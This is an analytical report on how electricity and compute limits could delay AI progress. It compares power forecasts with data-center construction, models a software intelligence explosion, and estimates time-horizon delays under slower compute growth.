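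Ostrovsky (2026) gives a higher figure in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide. He writes that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, and that supply will probably keep up because power is cheap compared with chips. He also writes that their power needs have roughly doubled every year. At that rate, they would grow from 20 GW at the end of 2025 to more than 100 GW during 2028, so even this forecast includes a considerable slowdown.

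### Predictions compared with construction

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the IT power of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. IT power covers computing hardware but not cooling. Epoch AI usually multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate a site's total power, which puts all three at or above a gigawatt. They have therefore reached the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for single campuses about four years early.

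The high end, 5 GW by 2030, looks less certain. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centers, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from New Carlisle's present size to Fairwater's planned size would have a doubling time of about 16 months, while the record has been doubling every ten months. Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started, so a faster project could still appear. Developers could also link sites, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

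Total capacity has grown much faster than early forecasts predicted. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that American AI would have 30 GW in 2030. That much will probably be in place by early 2027, if not sooner. In August 2025, EPRI assumed that AI had 10 GW worldwide, including 5 GW in the United States. Five months later, Epoch AI estimated the worldwide total at 30 GW. Some of that increase is real growth, but much of it comes from Epoch AI's different method, which starts from chip sales and multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover all other equipment.

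The same 30 GW is twice the 15 GW that Dean predicted for 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from his figure for power per chip. Dean assumed 1,000 watts for each H100, including its share of the data center's other power use, while Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed 1,700. At 1,700 watts each, the chips Dean predicted would have needed about 25 GW, so his forecast of the number of chips may have been close.

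No comparable total exists yet for late 2026, but it can be roughly estimated from the sales trend. Chips sold in 2025 added about 16 GW. If sales of computing capacity grew 2.5 times in 2026 and efficiency improved by 40%, chips sold in 2026 would add about 29 GW, for a total of nearly 60 GW. AI would then need almost as much power at the end of 2026 as Dean predicted for the end of 2027. The same correction raises his 2027 figure for the United States from 50 GW to 85 GW, which is more than the grid and on-site plants are likely to provide by then. Electricity may therefore limit the last part of the AI 2027 scenario, even though Dean didn't model it as a limit.

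Individual developers are harder to check. Dean assumed that the leading company would use an average of one million H100-equivalents in 2025 and four million in 2026. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which is consistent with the first figure. Averaging four million in 2026 would require about six million by the end of the year, which would need roughly 4 to 7 GW. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-center programme, had only 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects that it will pass 9 GW by 2029. OpenAI also uses capacity outside Stargate, but it will probably not reach 10 GW by December 2027. Forecasts for a single site one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the current estimate is 1.5 million.

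All these measurements are rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its site estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its tracker covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*).

Forecasts of power supply and demand have mostly been too low, which is a reason to doubt predictions that electricity is about to stop AI. EPRI's latest estimates are about 60% above those it made two years earlier, and BNEF's forecast for 2035 has risen about 2.5-fold in 15 months. But BNEF's latest increase reflects projects entering development, not capacity under construction. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that satellite tracking shows many on-site gas projects are at an early stage.

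### Which timelines would move

| Forecast | Power figure | Treatment of power | Effect on its dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scaling study (2024) | Campuses of 1 to 5 GW; about 6 GW for the largest run in 2030 | Modeled as a limit | None before 2030 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI (2025) | 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030 | Demand only; supply left out | None |
| Dean, for AI 2027 (2025) | 62 GW worldwide and about 10 GW for the leader in 2027 | Calculated from chips, then checked | None |
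| Epoch AI, lead times (2025) | None; power plants take 2 to 3 years | Part of a general compute slowdown | Trillion-dollar cluster moves from about 2030 to 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2025) | 7% of US electricity in 2030 | Predicted as an outcome | None stated; implies slow growth |
| Ostrovsky (2026) | 100 GW in the US by 2030 | Trend; supply will probably keep up | None |

Forecasts of the largest training run would change least, because one run uses a small part of all AI computing. If American AI has only 65 GW at the end of 2030, a developer with an eighth of that power could put half its share into one run, giving it 4 GW, the bottom of EPRI's range. With the shares that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, the run would get 17 GW. A leading developer could keep its largest run on trend despite slower growth in power by concentrating its supply, but that would leave less for its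 experiments and customers.

The early part of AI 2027 is also fairly safe from a power limit, because its main training run for 2026 needs about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, not far above what Colossus 2 holds. The acceleration in late 2027 is more vulnerable. Dean has the leader's compute grow from 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter to 15 million in the last, while the share spent on research experiments rises from 14% to 35%. If the leader's compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, it would end the year with about half of what was planned. It could still raise experiment compute from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents by shifting the shares as planned, but the scenario calls for more than 5 million. The resulting delay to superintelligence depends on whether AI researchers can improve software without more hardware.

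A power limit would give less reason to change the Forecasting Research Institute panel's dates, because the panel's median electricity forecast already implies slower growth than a plausible limit would allow. But panelists answered the questions on electricity and capabilities separately, so some may expect rapid progress that would require more electricity than they forecast.

Accounting for an electricity bottleneck would change GATE's results most. Epoch AI notes that the model doesn't represent construction time very explicitly. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, $25 trillion would pay for about 780 GW of data centers, slightly more than peak US electricity demand. Other forecasts that extend fourfold or fivefold yearly compute growth into the 2030s have the same weakness. Estimating how many years the bottleneck would add to their timelines requires a model of how capabilities depend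 on compute, such as the one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

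## Can software progress accelerate while hardware is fixed?

In the AI 2027 scenario, progress speeds up in late 2027 because AI systems take over improving AI software. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which could produce still better software, so progress might accelerate even if developers added no chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that AI research also uses compute, and that progress would slow once the supply of compute stopped growing.

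Both sides usually assume that hardware is completely fixed. A freeze on electricity supply would be a little milder, because more efficient chips would still increase compute by about 40% a year.

### Progress with a constant research effort

Economists who study innovation use a simple law for how research turns into progress. Let S stand for software efficiency, another name for algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate, g, is

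g = R / S^b

R is research effort, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, developers have to double their research effort every time software efficiency doubles to keep the same growth rate. Ideas get harder to find because researchers can find each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

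If research effort stays constant, every gain in S lowers the growth rate. Solving the equation gives

g = g0 / (1 + b × g0 × t)

where g0 is the growth rate at the start and t is the time in years. Suppose g0 is 1.1 a year, which compounds to a threefold gain each year, and b is 1. After three years the growth rate has fallen to 1.1 / (1 + 3.3), or about 0.26 a year, which is a gain of about 30% a year. Software efficiency has risen 4.3-fold over the three years. At the original pace it would have risen 27-fold.

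This suggests that a power freeze would slow growth in effective compute much more. If software kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow a hundredfold in 3.2 years under a freeze. With constant research effort and b equal to 1, the same growth would take about seven years.

Developers have avoided this slowdown so far by expanding. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to figures that Tadepalli cites, and its experiments have used more and more compute. During a freeze OpenAI could still hire people, but whether AI systems could take over their work matters more.

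### When AI systems do the research

Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. Any gain in efficiency then lets the same chips run more of them, so R rises along with S. If R grows in proportion to S^a, the growth law becomes

g = k × S^(a − b)

where k is a constant. Growth speeds up if a is greater than b, because each improvement then adds more research effort than the next improvement requires. The usual way to write this condition is r > 1, where r = a / b. If r is below 1, progress fades even with fully automated research. When software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an estimate of r.

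Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from fully automated research and put r between 1 and 4, according to Tadepalli's survey of published estimates. The survey's other central estimates range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models.

Both men also helped write a later paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It points out that software gains feed back quickly because a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture and install.

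Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast an explosion might be. They average three historical estimates, which gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. With the same a and b but a starting growth rate of 1.1 a year, effective compute would grow a hundredfold in about 1.8 years under a power freeze, compared with 2.1 years if power kept growing on trend and software did not accelerate.

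These speeds are uncertain. They assume that a is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their combined effect. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the effect, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If a is 1 and b is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. The uncertainty about r matters more, because two of the three historical estimates have 90% intervals that extend well below 1, where progress does not accelerate.

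Taken literally, the equation leads to infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible. In *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from Google DeepMind expects various kinds of friction to bend the curve into an S shape long before then, though nobody knows when.

Full automation is also a strong assumption. Tadepalli instead models AI systems taking over research tasks gradually, and finds that an explosion needs two kinds of progress. AI systems have to become able to do more of the tasks, or the remaining human work will limit the pace of research. They also have to use less compute for each task, since the fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks as automation proceeds.

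Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval: 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In a simulation that drew 200,000 sets of inputs from plausible ranges, 49% produced an explosion, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training runs. Including that compute would probably lower the 49%.

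### Compute as a second input

If a developer gets a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more compute for experiments, many of them may have to wait for compute. They might also make better use of each experiment by designing it more carefully or running a smaller version first.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, labor and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At higher values, extra labor can make up for missing compute. The table shows how much research effort rises when labor increases and experiment compute stays the same, assuming the two start with equal weight.

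| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 30 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how acceleration depends on this elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering and acceleration still requires r > 1. If it is exactly 1, r times labor's share of research must exceed 1. With a share of one half, r would have to exceed 2, which is higher than any central estimate in Tadepalli's survey.

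If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters less over a few years than in the long run. With an elasticity of 0.9, an endless explosion is impossible, but research effort could still rise several hundredfold before reaching its ceiling, which would allow a very large burst of progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could only double, and the growth rate would soon start to fall again. The argument that limited compute will prevent a dangerous acceleration therefore depends on the elasticity being well below 1.

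A cut in power would hurt research whatever the elasticity is, because automated researchers run on chips too. A developer that lost half its compute would lose half its AI labor as well as half its experiments, which would halve research effort in every row of the table.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The more easily compute can replace labor, the more these companies should have increased their compute per employee in response.

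The first estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went along with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. At that value, compute would be a good substitute for labor, and a compute shortage would not prevent an explosion.

Another version of the economic model counts experiments instead of raw compute. A method that works in a small AI model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make experiments and labor almost perfect complements.

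Both results come from the same purchases. Compute got cheaper, but the largest training runs grew faster than its price fell, so a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the input is raw compute, they were buying more of it as it got cheaper. But if the input is full-size experiments, they were spending more on them despite the rising price, presumably because staff couldn't replace them.

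More efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment, but it raises what a full-size run can achieve in the same proportion, so researchers still need full-size experiments. Better extrapolation from small runs would help, because if researchers could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already make some predictions from very small models, and think AI systems might find ways to improve these predictions. The second version of the model allows for extrapolation but not for improvements in it.

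Neither estimate is strong evidence. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In the first version, calculating compute prices differently lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as similar, but it is below the dividing line of 1.

The second version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of their second equation, and the number of full-size experiments each company can run never changes. They acknowledge this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI attributes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 to final training runs.

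*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the extreme case in which experiment compute is the only input to software research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. If research effort grew by 40% a year along with compute during a power freeze, and b were 1, effective compute would grow a hundredfold in a little over five years.

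### Gains that depend on scale

Some software improvements may be useful only to developers with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training language models of different sizes with and without recent improvements. They found little total gain from the improvements that help equally at every size.

They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage is large when developers have a lot of training compute and fairly small when they don't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting rates of progress as 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest.

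The difference changes the answer about acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that research staff has grown at a rate of 0.86 a year. Dividing the two rates of software progress by that figure gives an r of about 0.5 for small models and 1.07 for large ones. Under a freeze, the largest models would stay about the same size, so developers would still benefit from methods that already suit models of that size but would lose the extra gains from moving to larger ones. The true r would then be lower than estimates from years when compute was growing fast, a bias that Chan and colleagues also point out.

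Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which better software helps only until its level matches the amount of training compute. If a developer has 100 units of compute, raising software from level 10 to level 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

They also reply that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, as university researchers with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate how much such a search would find. The 1.5-fold rate for small models may be too pessimistic, since the best-funded developers haven't made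 small models their main goal.

### AI-led research in 2026

AI systems already do much of the work at AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

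These figures show who does the work, but not how much faster AI improves as a result. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, a company could automate nearly all its coding and speed up its research only a little.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their assumptions, progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

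The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

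Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research that depend on compute. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, the upper estimate would be only about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that r is 1. With an r of 1.89, the central estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and the engineers' own estimate would just exceed it. The threshold also leaves out scale-dependent gains. The evidence so far leans against self-sustaining acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve.

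METR tested more directly what happens when AI labor increases by having AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. If this pattern holds for larger models, running many more copies of current agents would do little to offset a shortage of compute, although better agents might get further.

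Acceleration could also begin before anyone noticed it. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model, in which each improvement takes time to produce a better research system. Just above the threshold, acceleration is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. Well above it, the time needed to build each new AI model limits the speed. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could shorten that time by improving an existing AI model instead of training a new one.

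In Burtsev's simplest model, the amount of compute affects how fast progress is but not whether it is self-reinforcing. A power cap would then slow an explosion but not prevent it. However, the same paper also allows for bottlenecks, such as limited experimental capacity, that stop good ideas from reaching the next model. If a power shortage left AI-generated ideas untested, it could weaken the feedback enough that progress would no longer be self-reinforcing.

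### An experiment that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, in which staff, compute and model size all grew together. Running the experiment with human researchers would be expensive, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labor instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

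The survey would probably reveal little about an explosion. With equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort by 46% if the elasticity is 2, by 41% if it is 1, and by 33% if it is 0.5. No manager could reliably tell these apart. A hundredfold increase in labor would raise effort 30-fold, tenfold or twofold for the same three elasticities, and a company could hardly miss those differences. A company couldn't hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could give some teams a hundred times as much AI labor while holding their experiment compute fixed.

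The company would also have to test the resulting methods in a large training run. If improvements found by teams with little compute still worked at full size, the case for a compute bottleneck would be much weaker. If they worked only in small models, extra AI labor could not make up for the missing chips.

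## A model of slower compute growth and the delay it causes

If extra AI labor can't make up for missing chips, slower compute growth will slow AI progress. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to estimate how many years of delay this would cause. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of tasks, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR had found that the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

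A ten-hour horizon at 50% success doesn't mean that a company can hand all its ten-hour tasks to AI. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. When several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, and the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher on average. Using the arithmetic mean would shift a forecast by roughly two months on the old trend but would barely affect the growth rate, which matters most in the model.

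### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model's first assumption is that the time horizon depends on the effective compute of the training run. The second is that algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, following the law of research progress from the previous section, with experiment compute as the only form of research effort.

When experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing r times as fast, where r is again the return on research effort. Compute therefore counts twice, once in the training run and once through the algorithms that experiments produce. If a developer expands training and experiments at the same rate, the result is

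growth of horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that s is about 0.45 and take r to be about 0.95, based on earlier work, so the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. In OpenAI's record, the horizon and compute have grown at nearly the same rate.

Compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that s stayed constant. If s remains constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

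Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year, or two doublings. Half that rate is one doubling a year, or twofold growth. The horizon then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from a five-hour horizon to a working month of about 160 hours takes five doublings, so it takes 70 months instead of 35, a delay of almost three years. A horizon that is ten doublings away arrives almost six years late. In general,

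delay = doublings still to come × old doubling time × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

Two trends can both be steady without one causing the other. OpenAI's staff and budget also grew exponentially over the same years. The causal claim comes from the model's assumptions, so it has to be tested another way.

### A test within model families

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. Developers train the models in each family with nearly the same methods, so most of the difference in ability should come from compute. If the theory is right, a given percentage increase in training compute should raise the horizon by a fixed percentage.

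Time horizon grows with training compute at roughly the same rate across model families. The researchers estimated most horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation among 30 data points. This rose to 95% when they adjusted for Meta having trained large and small Llama models on the same amount of text. With a slope of 0.45, ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

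The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Subtracting the contribution of compute from METR's trend leaves a gain of about 3.5 times a year, with a wide 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times. Ho and colleagues used another method and found a similar gain of three times a year.

Two model families provide little evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models, which would make long delays longer.

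### OpenAI's compute and the projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past compute from its research and training spending between 2018 and 2025, excluding the cost of serving customers. They estimated that spending from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted it to FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how much of their capacity it used.

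The model uses OpenAI's projections to 2030, which the technology news site The Information published in September 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers* summarises figures from the same month, with about $350 billion going to rented servers by 2030 and another $100 billion to reserve capacity. In the model's forecast, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028, then slows, and after 2030 keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate.

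| Task length | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed more because AI reaches them later, so more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed. One-month tasks are about two doublings longer than one-week tasks and are delayed two years more, so each doubling after the slowdown adds about a year of delay. On that basis, one-week tasks at 80% success would come about five years late, and tasks that need 98% success would be delayed most.

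If the forecast model allows for the flattening among large AI models, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at a 50% success rate grows from two years to seven. The choice of curve affects the forecast more than anything else, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

The assumed slowdown is also severe. An extra year per doubling means that the horizon doubles about every 19 months instead of every seven. If compute had been growing at the same pace as the horizon, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, its growth would slow to a factor of about 1.5. A plausible limit on American power is milder and, with the usual gains in chip efficiency, would still let compute grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 a year.

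### Adding research labor

Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, so they say it applies only until one begins. An explosion would shrink or eliminate the delays.

They also tried adding human researchers as a second input that can partly replace compute, but this changes the result only a little. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the 2.3-fold staff growth that Tadepalli cites, the reduction would be roughly 40%.

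Growth in AI labor might offset slower compute growth. In the same formula, if compute growth fell to half of 3.3 times a year, research labor would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to compensate. Epoch AI reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers is doubling roughly every month, which is far faster. But spending on agents is a poor measure of useful research, and the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which may be too high.

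A developer could also move compute from experiments to training. If it raised the training share from a tenth to a fifth, the model implies that the horizon would be about 30% longer once algorithms had adjusted to the smaller amount of compute for experiments. This one-time gain equals less than three months of progress at the old pace.

### Faster doubling since 2024

METR's measurements since 2024 show the time horizon doubling much faster than every seven months. Faster doubling shortens the projected delays in two ways. Each remaining doubling takes less time, so stretching it by a given proportion adds fewer months. AI also reaches more milestones before compute growth slows.

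If the horizon was five hours at the end of 2025 and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month in about August 2027. That is before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins around 2028, so the four-year delay for one-month tasks at 50% success would disappear. Longer tasks would still arrive late, but each doubling after the slowdown begins would add about seven months of delay instead of twelve.

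This assumes the faster pace would last if compute kept growing, but the pace may be temporary. Developers have recently put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what works. They can't keep raising its share of training compute for long. If this shift explains the acceleration, the horizon would return to its old growth rate from a higher starting point, and the original estimates for distant milestones would be too long by less than about a year.

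The acceleration is a problem for the theory either way, because Whitfill and colleagues infer that s is constant from two steady trends, and one of them, the growth of the horizon, is no longer steady. In their model, the horizon should grow faster only if compute grows faster or developers change how they divide it.

### Larger spending plans

OpenAI now plans to spend far more than the forecast assumed. It told investors in February 2026 that it aimed for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, and a July presentation gave a figure of about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Some of that increase may only reflect the inclusion of infrastructure.

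More money postpones the slowdown, but only by months. If spending triples every year, cumulative spending does too, so a budget of $856 billion lasts seven to ten months longer than one of $350 billion to $450 billion. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that allows one to one and a half more doublings before the slowdown. Each doubling after the slowdown takes an extra year, so the larger budget would shorten the longer delays by one to one and a half years.

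OpenAI may not spend that much. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that the computing contracts OpenAI has disclosed come to $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (reported by Yang, 2026, for the Chinese news site DoNews). Bernstein warns that construction delays could push some of this spending back. If OpenAI spends $614 billion, the saving would be between half a year and a year.

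Compute spending shows no slowdown so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put its growth at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A dollar also buys more compute each year, so the amount of compute is growing even faster. These rates support the forecast's assumption of fast growth until about 2028, but they are only weak evidence about the years after that, when the delay builds up. The two companies' figures are also hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic pays for the compute when other companies' cloud services sell its models, while OpenAI did not, at least before 2026.

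Total compute spending includes the cost of serving customers, which the model leaves out. At Anthropic, total spending therefore understates growth in research compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's spending on training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.9 billion a year later. That is a nearly fivefold increase, while total compute spending rose 3.8-fold. The shift toward research should bring milestones forward, but research already accounts for about two thirds of compute spending, so its share can grow by at most a factor of 1.5.

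### Turning gigawatts into years

The same method can estimate the effect of an electricity shortage. The figures below are illustrative and shouldn't be read as a forecast. They depend on the assumptions that the leading developers' compute grows at the same rate as total American AI compute and that the old seven-month trend is the right starting point.

In the mild case, American AI power grows from 20 GW at the end of 2025 to 155 GW at the end of 2030. Developers want 255 GW, the level implied by SemiAnalysis's demand forecast, so they are 100 GW short. The calculation then has three steps:

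1. Going from 20 to 155 GW in five years means growing 1.5 times a year.
2. Chips that become 40% more efficient each year raise this to 2.1 times a year for compute.
3. On past trends, compute grew 3.1 times a year. Comparing the logarithms of 2.1 and 3.1 gives a growth rate 66% as high, so the horizon doubles every 10.6 months instead of every seven.

In the severe case, AI gets only half of the grid's new accredited capacity and no on-site power. It reaches 65 GW and falls 190 GW short.

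| American AI power at the end of 2030 | Compute growth | Horizon doubling time | Time from 5 hours to a working month | Delay caused by the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 GW (demand met) | 2.3 times a year | 9 months | 3.9 years | None |
| 155 GW (mild) | 2.1 times a year | 11 months | 4.4 years | About 6 months |
| 65 GW (severe) | 1.8 times a year | 14 months | 5.7 years | About 22 months |

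Progress slows even when developers get all the power they want, because their demand for it grows more slowly than before. On the old trend, the same gain takes 2.9 years. Blaming electricity for the whole difference from that trend would overstate its effect by about a year in both cases.

The two delays shrink to roughly 4 and 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. A leading developer could shorten them further by taking a larger share of the available power. The delays would grow if returns to compute flattened as models got larger.

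Adding an electricity delay to one that comes from OpenAI's budget could count the same slowdown twice. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, or about $8.5 billion a year if the up-front cost is spread over five years. OpenAI's contracted peak of $184 billion a year would then pay for at most 22 GW, and less once its suppliers take a profit. To reach 22 GW from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity would have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is no faster than a plausible power limit would allow. The $856 billion plan would pay for up to 20 GW on average from 2026 to 2030, about ten times the capacity at the end of 2025, so under that plan electricity could limit OpenAI's growth before its budget does.

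The method works less well for a power freeze. When compute growth slows, algorithmic progress takes time to slow to its new pace. Whitfill and colleagues can ignore this lag because it lasts only months when compute is growing fast. Under a freeze, compute grows 40% a year and the lag lasts for years. With r equal to 1, a hundredfold gain in effective compute would take almost seven years under the proportional rule, but a little over five under the full growth law.

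The formula fails when compute shrinks, because it predicts a shorter time horizon even though the company still has its earlier models.

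## A simulated tenfold compute cut during takeoff

A company that loses most of its chips keeps the models it has already trained but can only improve on them slowly. A modified version of the AI Futures Model separates these two effects and estimates that AI takeoff would be about six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, described the original model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). One of its main milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecast this milestone for mid-2028. The group has since shortened its timelines, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

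The sixfold figure comes from comparing two companies that reach the same capability milestone. One keeps all its compute, the other loses nine tenths of it, and neither company's compute grows afterward. If the first needs a year to reach the next milestone, the second needs about six. The figure therefore measures the effect of a cut relative to a freeze in compute.

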